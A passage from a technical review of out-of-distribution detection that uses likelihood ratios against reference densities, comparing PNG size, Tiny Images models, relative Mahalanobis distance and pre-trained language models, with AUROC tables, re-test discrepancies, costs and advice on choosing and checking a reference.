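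The ratio should work poorly on outliers with familiar large structures but unfamiliar texture, such as CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, because it is designed to discard texture. It is also unclear how well the ratio works on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because it shares some classes with CIFAR-10.

Each input needs one pass through each model. The full model accounts for most of the computation, because the local network is small (2.75 megabytes) and the computation it needs to predict a pixel grows with h², not with the size of the image.

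### Relative Mahalanobis distance

If texture is a nuisance, another option is to stop modelling pixels. A classifier turns each image into a vector of features, z, just before its final layer. In 2021, Ren and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to these features. Let μ_k be the average feature vector for class k and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all the classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from class k is

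MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

The standard detector uses the distance to the nearest class. The relative version subtracts MD_0(z), the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

RMD(z) = min_k MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).

A high RMD marks the input as OOD. The log-density of a Gaussian is −MD/2 plus a constant, so −RMD/2 equals max_k log p_k(z) − log p_0(z), up to a constant. The single Gaussian p_0 is therefore the reference density, and it needs no data beyond the training set.

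The subtraction is meant to cancel the effect of features that do not distinguish classes. Along such a feature, the class Gaussians and the single Gaussian nearly coincide, so its contributions to the two distances cancel. For a classifier of CIFAR-100 tested on CIFAR-10, only the 120 directions of greatest variance separated inliers from outliers, although the remaining directions contributed much of the ordinary distance. In a simulation where outliers differed from inliers in just one of many dimensions, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.000.

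On real data, the benefit depends heavily on how the features were trained. The table gives AUROCs for a Wide-ResNet, a Vision Transformer, and BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. CLINC is a collection of user requests in which the outliers match none of the known intents.

| Network | Test | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
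| Vision Transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, pre-trained only | CLINC | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 0.979 | 0.976 |

A general-purpose network computes many features unrelated to the classes at hand, so the reference has much to cancel. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the in-distribution labels removes most of these features. Fine-tuning improved the detectors far more than the reference did, and afterwards the relative distance was slightly worse than the plain distance. The bacterial benchmark was the main exception. For a third image network, the paper lists identical scores before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which is probably a copying error.

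Ren and colleagues tried replacing the Gaussians with small normalizing flows, which are more flexible, but this did not help. The ratio scored 0.783 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with the flows, compared with 0.810 with Gaussians on the same kind of network.

The formula can also miss an outlier that is extreme only in features the classes share, because both distances are then large and their difference is close to zero. The ordinary distance would flag such an input. Near-OOD inputs are seldom like this, but more distant ones might be.

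*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the method relies on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over between datasets, and that it weakens in high dimensions because correlations between features become hard to estimate. With 1,000 features, for example, each covariance matrix has about 500,000 separate entries to estimate.

Better covariance estimates seem to help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and raises the average AUROC of the ordinary distance from 0.688 to 0.798 over a set of near-OOD tests. The adjustment also improves the relative distance, which suggests that subtracting p_0 does not correct all the errors in Σ.

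Relative Mahalanobis distance adds very little computation to a system that already runs the classifier. The system already has the features, so it only needs to compute one distance per class and one for the reference, or 101 distances for CIFAR-100. Unlike the pixel-based methods, the method requires class labels for the training data.

### Fine-tuned and pre-trained language models

Developers of language models usually train them in two stages. They first train a model on an enormous and varied collection of text, and then they or somebody else fine-tune a copy on a narrower collection. These are the first two steps of the method that Schirrmeister and colleagues used for images. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* takes the remaining step and uses the ratio of the two models to detect OOD text:

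LLR(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_pre(x).

A low value marks the text as OOD.

The pre-trained model is a broad reference that the user doesn't have to train, since anyone who fine-tunes a published model already has the original weights. The fine-tuned and pre-trained models also share an architecture and starting point, which probably helps their errors cancel, as it did with Glow.

Grammar, common phrases and the difficulty of rare names should all cancel in the ratio, because both models have learned roughly the same things about them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on legal contracts. A clause from a new contract might have a log-likelihood of −70 under the pre-trained model and −50 under the fine-tuned one, for an LLR of 20. A famous nursery rhyme of the same length might score −10 and −25, for an LLR of −15. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone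 would rank the rhyme as more familiar than the contract, because the model still retains the rhyme from pre-training, but the LLR correctly ranks the contract higher.

In this example, fine-tuning has also made the model worse at predicting rhymes. This forgetting is usually a nuisance, but here it makes outliers easier to detect by lowering their LLR.

The mean-gap formula implies that the method works on average if fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of inliers more than that of outliers. This is doubtful for near-OOD text, because a model fine-tuned on one bank's customer enquiries will also get better at predicting another bank's. It is also doubtful when the pre-training text already covers the in-distribution source thoroughly, since fine-tuning then changes little and the LLR stays close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar text. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a format, such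 as answering questions politely, the ratio may detect differences in format but not in subject.

The LLR is a sum over tokens (words or parts of words), so longer texts tend to have more extreme values. Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but it ignores that a longer text provides more evidence.

The objection to Tiny Images also applies here, because a pre-training collection may contain text very similar to the test outliers, or even the benchmark itself. Results on public benchmarks may therefore not show how the detector would handle text unlike anything in that collection.

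Scoring a text takes one forward pass through each model, about twice the computation of plain likelihood. Keeping both models loaded can take a lot of memory, but some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. With these methods a single copy is enough, because switching off the additional weights gives the reference model.

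## How the choice of reference changes detection

Published scores for different references are hard to compare because each group trained its own density models and prepared its own test images. Schirrmeister and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by keeping the in-distribution models and held-out test images fixed and changing only the reference.

The in-distribution model was either a Glow or a PixelCNN++. Each was scored without a reference and with each of three references: PNG, a Glow trained on Tiny Images, and a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images. The column headings in the AUROC table give the in-distribution model and then the reference, with PixelCNN++ shortened to PCNN. All figures are averages over three training runs.

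| Trained on | Tested against | Glow, none | Glow, PNG | Glow, Tiny Glow | Glow, Tiny PCNN | PCNN, none | PCNN, PNG | PCNN, Tiny Glow | PCNN, Tiny PCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.813 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
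| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.126 | 0.823 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 | 0.183 | 0.137 | 0.764 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.491 | 0.442 | 0.483 | 0.545 |
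| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.191 | 0.717 | 0.827 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| Mean | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.763 | 0.862 | 0.870 |

A reference with the same architecture as the in-distribution model was the only option that beat plain likelihood on all nine pairs for both architectures. Small differences, such as 0.862 versus 0.870 in the last row, mean little because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.031 in a related experiment with the outlier loss, for CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

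### When a reference does harm

PNG raised Glow's average but lowered its score on every pair with SVHN as the training data. Against CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.744. The mean-gap formula explains why a reference that helps in one direction tends to hurt in the other. Subtracting log p_ref changes the gap between the mean scores of inliers and outliers by

(mean of log p_ref over outliers) − (mean of log p_ref over inliers).

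Swapping the two datasets while keeping the same reference changes the sign of this quantity but not its size. Any fixed reference that widens the gap for CIFAR-10 against SVHN therefore narrows it by the same number of bits for SVHN against CIFAR-10. For example, SVHN images make small PNG files, so a reference based on PNG size improves detection when they are the outliers but worsens it when they are the inliers.

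The Glow trained on Tiny Images follows the same rule. It encodes SVHN at 2.34 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 at 3.41, so dividing by its likelihood narrows the gap for the SVHN model by 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. Yet the AUROC rose to 1.000, because AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation between images. This reference ranks images almost exactly as the in-distribution Glow does, so subtracting its log-likelihood removes much of the gap but even more of the variation. PNG compresses images using different regularities, so more of the variation remains. Schirrmeister and colleagues give a similar explanation, that Glow encodes low-level features differently from PNG.

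This result also exposes a problem with the criterion Li and colleagues propose in *Resultant*, that a new score should never do worse than plain likelihood, as measured by whether it widens the mean gap. By the swapping argument, no fixed reference can widen the gap in both directions. The Tiny Images Glow would also fail this criterion on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where it achieves near-perfect detection. Their goal is sensible, but AUROC is a better way to check it.

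A reference can also worsen detection when the score contains little for it to remove. On its own, the last scale of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detects SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929. Dividing by the last scale of the Tiny Images model lowered the AUROC to 0.836 for SVHN and from 0.828 to 0.751 for LSUN. Only CIFAR-100 improved, from 0.600 to 0.661. Schirrmeister and colleagues had not expected the ratio to work best at this scale, because the features common to all natural images mainly affect the earlier scales.

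### Matching the architectures

With a PixelCNN++ as the reference, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.166 against SVHN. The reverse pairing, a PixelCNN++ with a Glow as the reference, scored 0.948. To see why, write G for Glow and P for PixelCNN++, and split the LLR of the failed pairing into two parts:

log p_in,G − log p_ref,P = [log p_in,G − log p_ref,G] + [log p_ref,G − log p_ref,P].

The first bracket is the ratio with matched architectures, which works well. The second compares two models trained on Tiny Images, so it measures only how much better one architecture compresses x than the other and doesn't depend on the in-distribution data.

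PixelCNN++ compresses photographs much better than Glow, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on CIFAR-10, where their PixelCNN used 0.48 fewer bits per dimension than their Glow on CIFAR-10 images and 0.26 fewer on SVHN house numbers. The difference is about 680 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Fine-tuning Glow on CIFAR-10 saves only about 150 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the difference in architecture can easily decide the ranking. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is only rough.

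In the reverse pairing the second bracket changes sign, so the same difference between architectures now favours the photographs. The score of 0.948 is therefore partly luck. If this explanation is right, the two mismatched pairings should differ from the matched results in opposite directions. They do on five of the six dataset pairs that use a CIFAR dataset for training, but on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 both fall. The architecture term probably has about the same average on both datasets and so mostly adds noise.

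The failed pairing's overall average is misleadingly high because it scores 1.000 on all three dataset pairs with SVHN as the training data. On the other six pairs, it averages 0.297, compared with 0.426 for Glow without a reference.

Each in-distribution model began as a copy of the Tiny Images model of its own type, so switching to a mismatched reference changes the architecture and also removes the shared initial weights. A Glow model paired with a Glow reference trained from different random weights might give results between the matched and mismatched ones.

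### Near-OOD data

No reference helped much in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The best score was 0.668 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and 0.545 with CIFAR-100. For exact models, the mean log-likelihood ratio of inliers exceeds that of outliers by KL(p‖p_ref) + KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖p_ref), where inliers have density p and outliers have density r. As r approaches p, the middle term shrinks and the other two terms cancel, whatever the reference is.

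The code lengths of the trained models suggest that the likelihood ratio provides little signal for detection. The Tiny Images Glow encodes CIFAR-100 at 3.43 bits per dimension, and so does a Glow trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch. Fine-tuning the Tiny Images model lowers this to 3.39, a reduction of about 120 bits per image. Some of that reduction must carry over to CIFAR-10, since the two datasets contain similar photographs. It probably carries over better from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than the other way round, because a model of a hundred categories learns more general features. That would explain why detection is harder with CIFAR-100 as the training data.

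PNG's effect on this pair follows the swapping rule. With Glow, it raised the score from 0.517 to 0.573 in one direction and lowered it from 0.492 to 0.441 in the other. This would happen if CIFAR-100 images compressed to slightly smaller PNG files, so the improvement is not evidence that the ratio detects unfamiliar objects.

### What other groups found

Several groups have re-tested the perturbed background model and the PNG reference. The table below shows their results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN alongside the original ones. The last column gives the PNG result with the two datasets swapped.

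| Test | Likelihood | Perturbed background | PNG | PNG, datasets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.931 | – | – |
| Serrà and colleagues, Glow | 0.083 | – | 0.787 | – |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues, Glow | 0.088 | – | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| Choi and colleagues, VAE | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.910 | – |
| Choi and colleagues, Glow | – | 0.479 | 0.882 | – |
| Li and colleagues, VAE | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.757 | 0.993 |
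| Bomatter and colleagues, flow matching | 0.105 | – | 0.782 | 0.729 |

PNG does work on this pair. Serrà and colleagues scored the model's own training images, which makes a detector look better than it is, but tests on held-out images gave some results better than theirs and some worse. Their claim that the complexity score hardly ever does worse than likelihood has not held up. They never trained a model on SVHN or CelebA, and in some later tests with models trained on those datasets, the score did much worse than likelihood.

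The perturbed background model failed on SVHN in all three re-tests but did well on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, scoring between 0.844 and 0.961. None of these tests used PixelCNN++, so they don't refute the original score of 0.931. On the VAE that Choi and colleagues tested, the ratio scored about the same as plain likelihood, so the background model seems to have corrected almost nothing.

Xiao and colleagues also found that both methods work much less well on VAEs. They suggest this is because a VAE's likelihoods span a narrower range. Their VAE encoded CIFAR-10 at 4.12 bits per dimension and SVHN at 3.63, a difference of 0.49, whereas the difference for Glow was 1.40. They think a VAE's bottleneck makes it discard some information in an image, while the other models are designed to account for every pixel.

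This cannot fully explain why the background model failed, since it also failed on Glow, but it fits the PNG results better. A file's size does not depend on the density model, so a correction that suits Glow may be too large for a VAE. Too large a correction makes simple outliers easier to detect and complex ones harder. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the PNG score on the VAE was 0.910 for house numbers but 0.172 for noise images. On Glow it was 0.882 for house numbers and 1.000 for noise.

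The code lengths from Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this. Noise took 5.33 more bits per dimension to encode than a CIFAR-10 photograph under Glow, but only 1.86 more under the VAE. If PNG files of noise are larger than those of photographs by an amount between these two figures, in bits per dimension, subtracting the file size would reverse the ranking for the VAE but not for Glow. However, the VAE encoded noise at 5.98 bits per dimension, which is impossible for uniform noise, so either the images were less random than that or the figure is wrong.

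The re-tests are not fully independent. Choi and colleagues ran the background model, the PNG score and likelihood regret with code that Xiao and colleagues published, so a mistake in that code would affect both papers.

### Disagreements between the re-tests

The strangest conflict is over models trained on CelebA and tested against CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues found that using PNG as the reference lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224, while Li and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC from 0.278 to 0.759.

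The swapping rule helps to locate the cause. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CelebA as the outliers, PNG raised the score from 0.496 to 0.615 for Bomatter and colleagues but lowered it from 0.572 to 0.507 for Li and colleagues. Both results are consistent with the rule, but faces seem to have compressed better than CIFAR-10 photographs in one study and worse in the other. Since PNG sizes depend only on the images, the two groups probably cropped or shrank the faces differently. Differences in the density models may also have contributed.

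With PNG, Li and colleagues report 0.993 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, while the other groups report between 0.729 and 0.768. Image preparation does not obviously explain the disagreement, because the images in both datasets are already 32 by 32 pixels and need no resizing. A VAE's narrow range of likelihoods should also make PNG more harmful here. The cause is unclear, and this one result is weak evidence that PNG is safe on VAEs.

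Bomatter and colleagues also found that dividing by the PNG density lowered the AUROC in both directions for one pair of datasets, from 0.999 to 0.884 for SVHN against CelebA and from 0.179 to 0.077 for CelebA against SVHN. The mean gap cannot have narrowed both times, so the spread or shape of the score distributions must have changed too. When a detector ranks two datasets in the wrong order, reducing the spread of the scores lowers the AUROC.

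Results for JPEG2000 also conflict. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues confirmed the excellent result that Serrà and colleagues had reported on SVHN, getting 0.969 compared with the original 0.974. On CelebA, however, they got 0.381, compared with the original 0.701. Serrà and colleagues used training images, which probably explains part of this drop, but the drop seems too large for that alone.

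Likelihood regret has held up better. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.953 and Li and colleagues got 0.855, compared with 0.875 in the original table. But its AUROC on SVHN was only 0.349 when the training data was CIFAR-100, a serious weakness that the original experiments did not reveal.

For the ratio between layers of a hierarchical VAE, Li and colleagues list 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Both figures match those Havtorn and colleagues published, so they may be copies. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list 0.642, far below the original 0.939. This gap may arise because the best layer to use varies between datasets.

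A single overall score can hide these differences. Choi and colleagues mixed a thousand images from each of ten outlier datasets. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, PNG scored 0.932 on this mixture, while the perturbed background model scored 0.319. The mixture contains no CIFAR-100 images, and six of its ten datasets consist of greyscale characters, greyscale clothing or single-colour images. A reference that detects simple images will do well on such a mixture even if it fails on photographs.

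None of these groups tested a reference trained on Tiny Images or the reference restricted to nearby pixels, so the best results in the comparison by Schirrmeister and colleagues still come only from the people who proposed the method.

The newest benchmark, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026), compares eight detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Four of the detectors use a classifier. The other four, which include plain likelihood and the typicality test, use a flow-matching model. The study doesn't include a likelihood ratio or complexity score, so it doesn't show how well a reference would work on such recordings.

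### What each reference costs

The references differ more in what they require than in how fast they run.

| Reference | Extra training | Other requirements | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of perturbed data | One model per in-distribution dataset, plus one for each setting tried | Validation outliers, real or simulated | A second likelihood |
| Lossless compressor | None | A compressor suited to the data | One compression |
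| Model of a broad dataset | One model, reusable for narrower datasets | A large and varied collection | A second likelihood |
| Model of nearby pixels | One small model per in-distribution dataset | A choice of how many pixels to include | A second, cheaper likelihood |
| Refitted VAE encoder | None | A VAE | A second likelihood estimate and about 100 optimisation steps |
| Single Gaussian over features | One Gaussian fit | A classifier and class labels | One distance calculation |
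| Pre-trained language model | None beyond the fine-tuning | The original weights | A second forward pass |

Training is the most time-consuming step for image models. Schirrmeister and colleagues needed between two and eight days on one graphics card for each experiment, even after they cut the PixelCNN++ training from 5,000 epochs to 120. At two days per model, trying the nine combinations of settings that Ren and colleagues tried on Fashion-MNIST would take 18 days. A single model of a broad dataset takes about as long to train as one of those nine and can be reused as the reference for every narrower dataset.

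Computation time per input is mostly a concern for likelihood regret. Choi and colleagues timed it at about 2.5 images per second, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take more than an hour. ROSE, their own single-model score, would need about a minute and a half. A VAE also makes every other ratio slower than it appears in the table, because each likelihood estimate averages over several samples of the hidden variables (Choi and colleagues used 20).

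The effort needed to obtain suitable data is harder to measure. Bomatter and colleagues object that ratio methods need a background model trained on OOD data, which is often unavailable. The objection is fair for the broad-dataset method and for the tuning that perturbation requires, but it is too sweeping for ratio methods in general, since a perturbed copy of the training data is always available.

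### Choosing a reference

A broad dataset is the best starting point for the reference when one exists. The in-distribution model should have the same architecture as the reference and start as a copy of it. This was the only arrangement that never did worse than plain likelihood in the controlled comparison. The broad dataset needs no labels, and Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that joining existing datasets could produce one. Their results on brain scans suggest that it should come from the same general field as the in-distribution data if possible.

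Without such a collection, the choice depends on which outliers are likely. PNG suits a detector trained on complex images that mainly has to catch simpler ones. It is a poor choice when the training images are simple, because likelihood alone probably works already and PNG can make detection much worse. A perturbed background model makes most sense when the perturbation resembles a real difference between sources, as random mutation partly does for DNA. For a VAE, likelihood regret has the best record in the re-tests, if its slowness is acceptable for the application.

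No ratio of pixel densities is a good choice if the important outliers are near-OOD. Scores based on a classifier's features, or a classifier trained with examples like the expected outliers, have done much better at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

### Checking a reference

Some problems with a reference can be found without any outliers. The average LLR on held-out inliers estimates KL(p‖p_ref) − KL(p‖p_in). If it is negative, the reference fits the inliers better than the in-distribution model does. A Glow with a PixelCNN++ reference would probably have a negative average on CIFAR-10, because PixelCNN++ compresses photographs much better than Glow does. A positive average is only weak evidence that the pair will detect outliers, because it doesn't measure how the two models behave on them.

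One can also plot the LLR of held-out inliers against their compressed size, as Bomatter and colleagues did for likelihood and the typicality test. If the LLR still rises or falls steadily with compressed size, the reference has corrected too little or too much, and the detector will tend to flag unusually simple or complex inliers.

Tests with outliers should include datasets that are simpler than the inliers, more complex than them, and closely similar to them. Each test should compare the likelihood ratio with plain likelihood on the same held-out images, to show whether the ratio makes detection worse. Where possible, the test should also be repeated with the inlier and outlier datasets swapped. The final test should exclude any outliers used to choose settings, and images from every dataset should be prepared in the same way, since preparation seems to matter a lot for CelebA.

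Even on a single dataset, results can be misleading if the images are always presented in the same way. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the Gaussian-blur reference detected SVHN well at normal brightness but scored only 0.312 on the same images at 1.8 times that brightness.

The EEG benchmark is a good template for testing this kind of variation. Bomatter and Gouk altered held-out recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as swapping electrodes or using the wrong sampling rate, and applied most of the changes at three levels of severity. Each altered recording is paired with its original, so any difference in score must come from the alteration. One alteration removes high frequencies, which makes the signal smoother. Testing a ratio method on these smoother recordings would show whether the reference corrects for simplicity in data other than images.

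They also measured how the accuracy of a diagnostic classifier varied with the detector's score. A reference can improve AUROC without making the system more reliable, for instance if the classifier already handles the newly detected outliers correctly. The classifier-based detectors recognised altered recordings poorly but still helped to predict which diagnoses would be wrong. It could therefore be worth combining a likelihood ratio with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.
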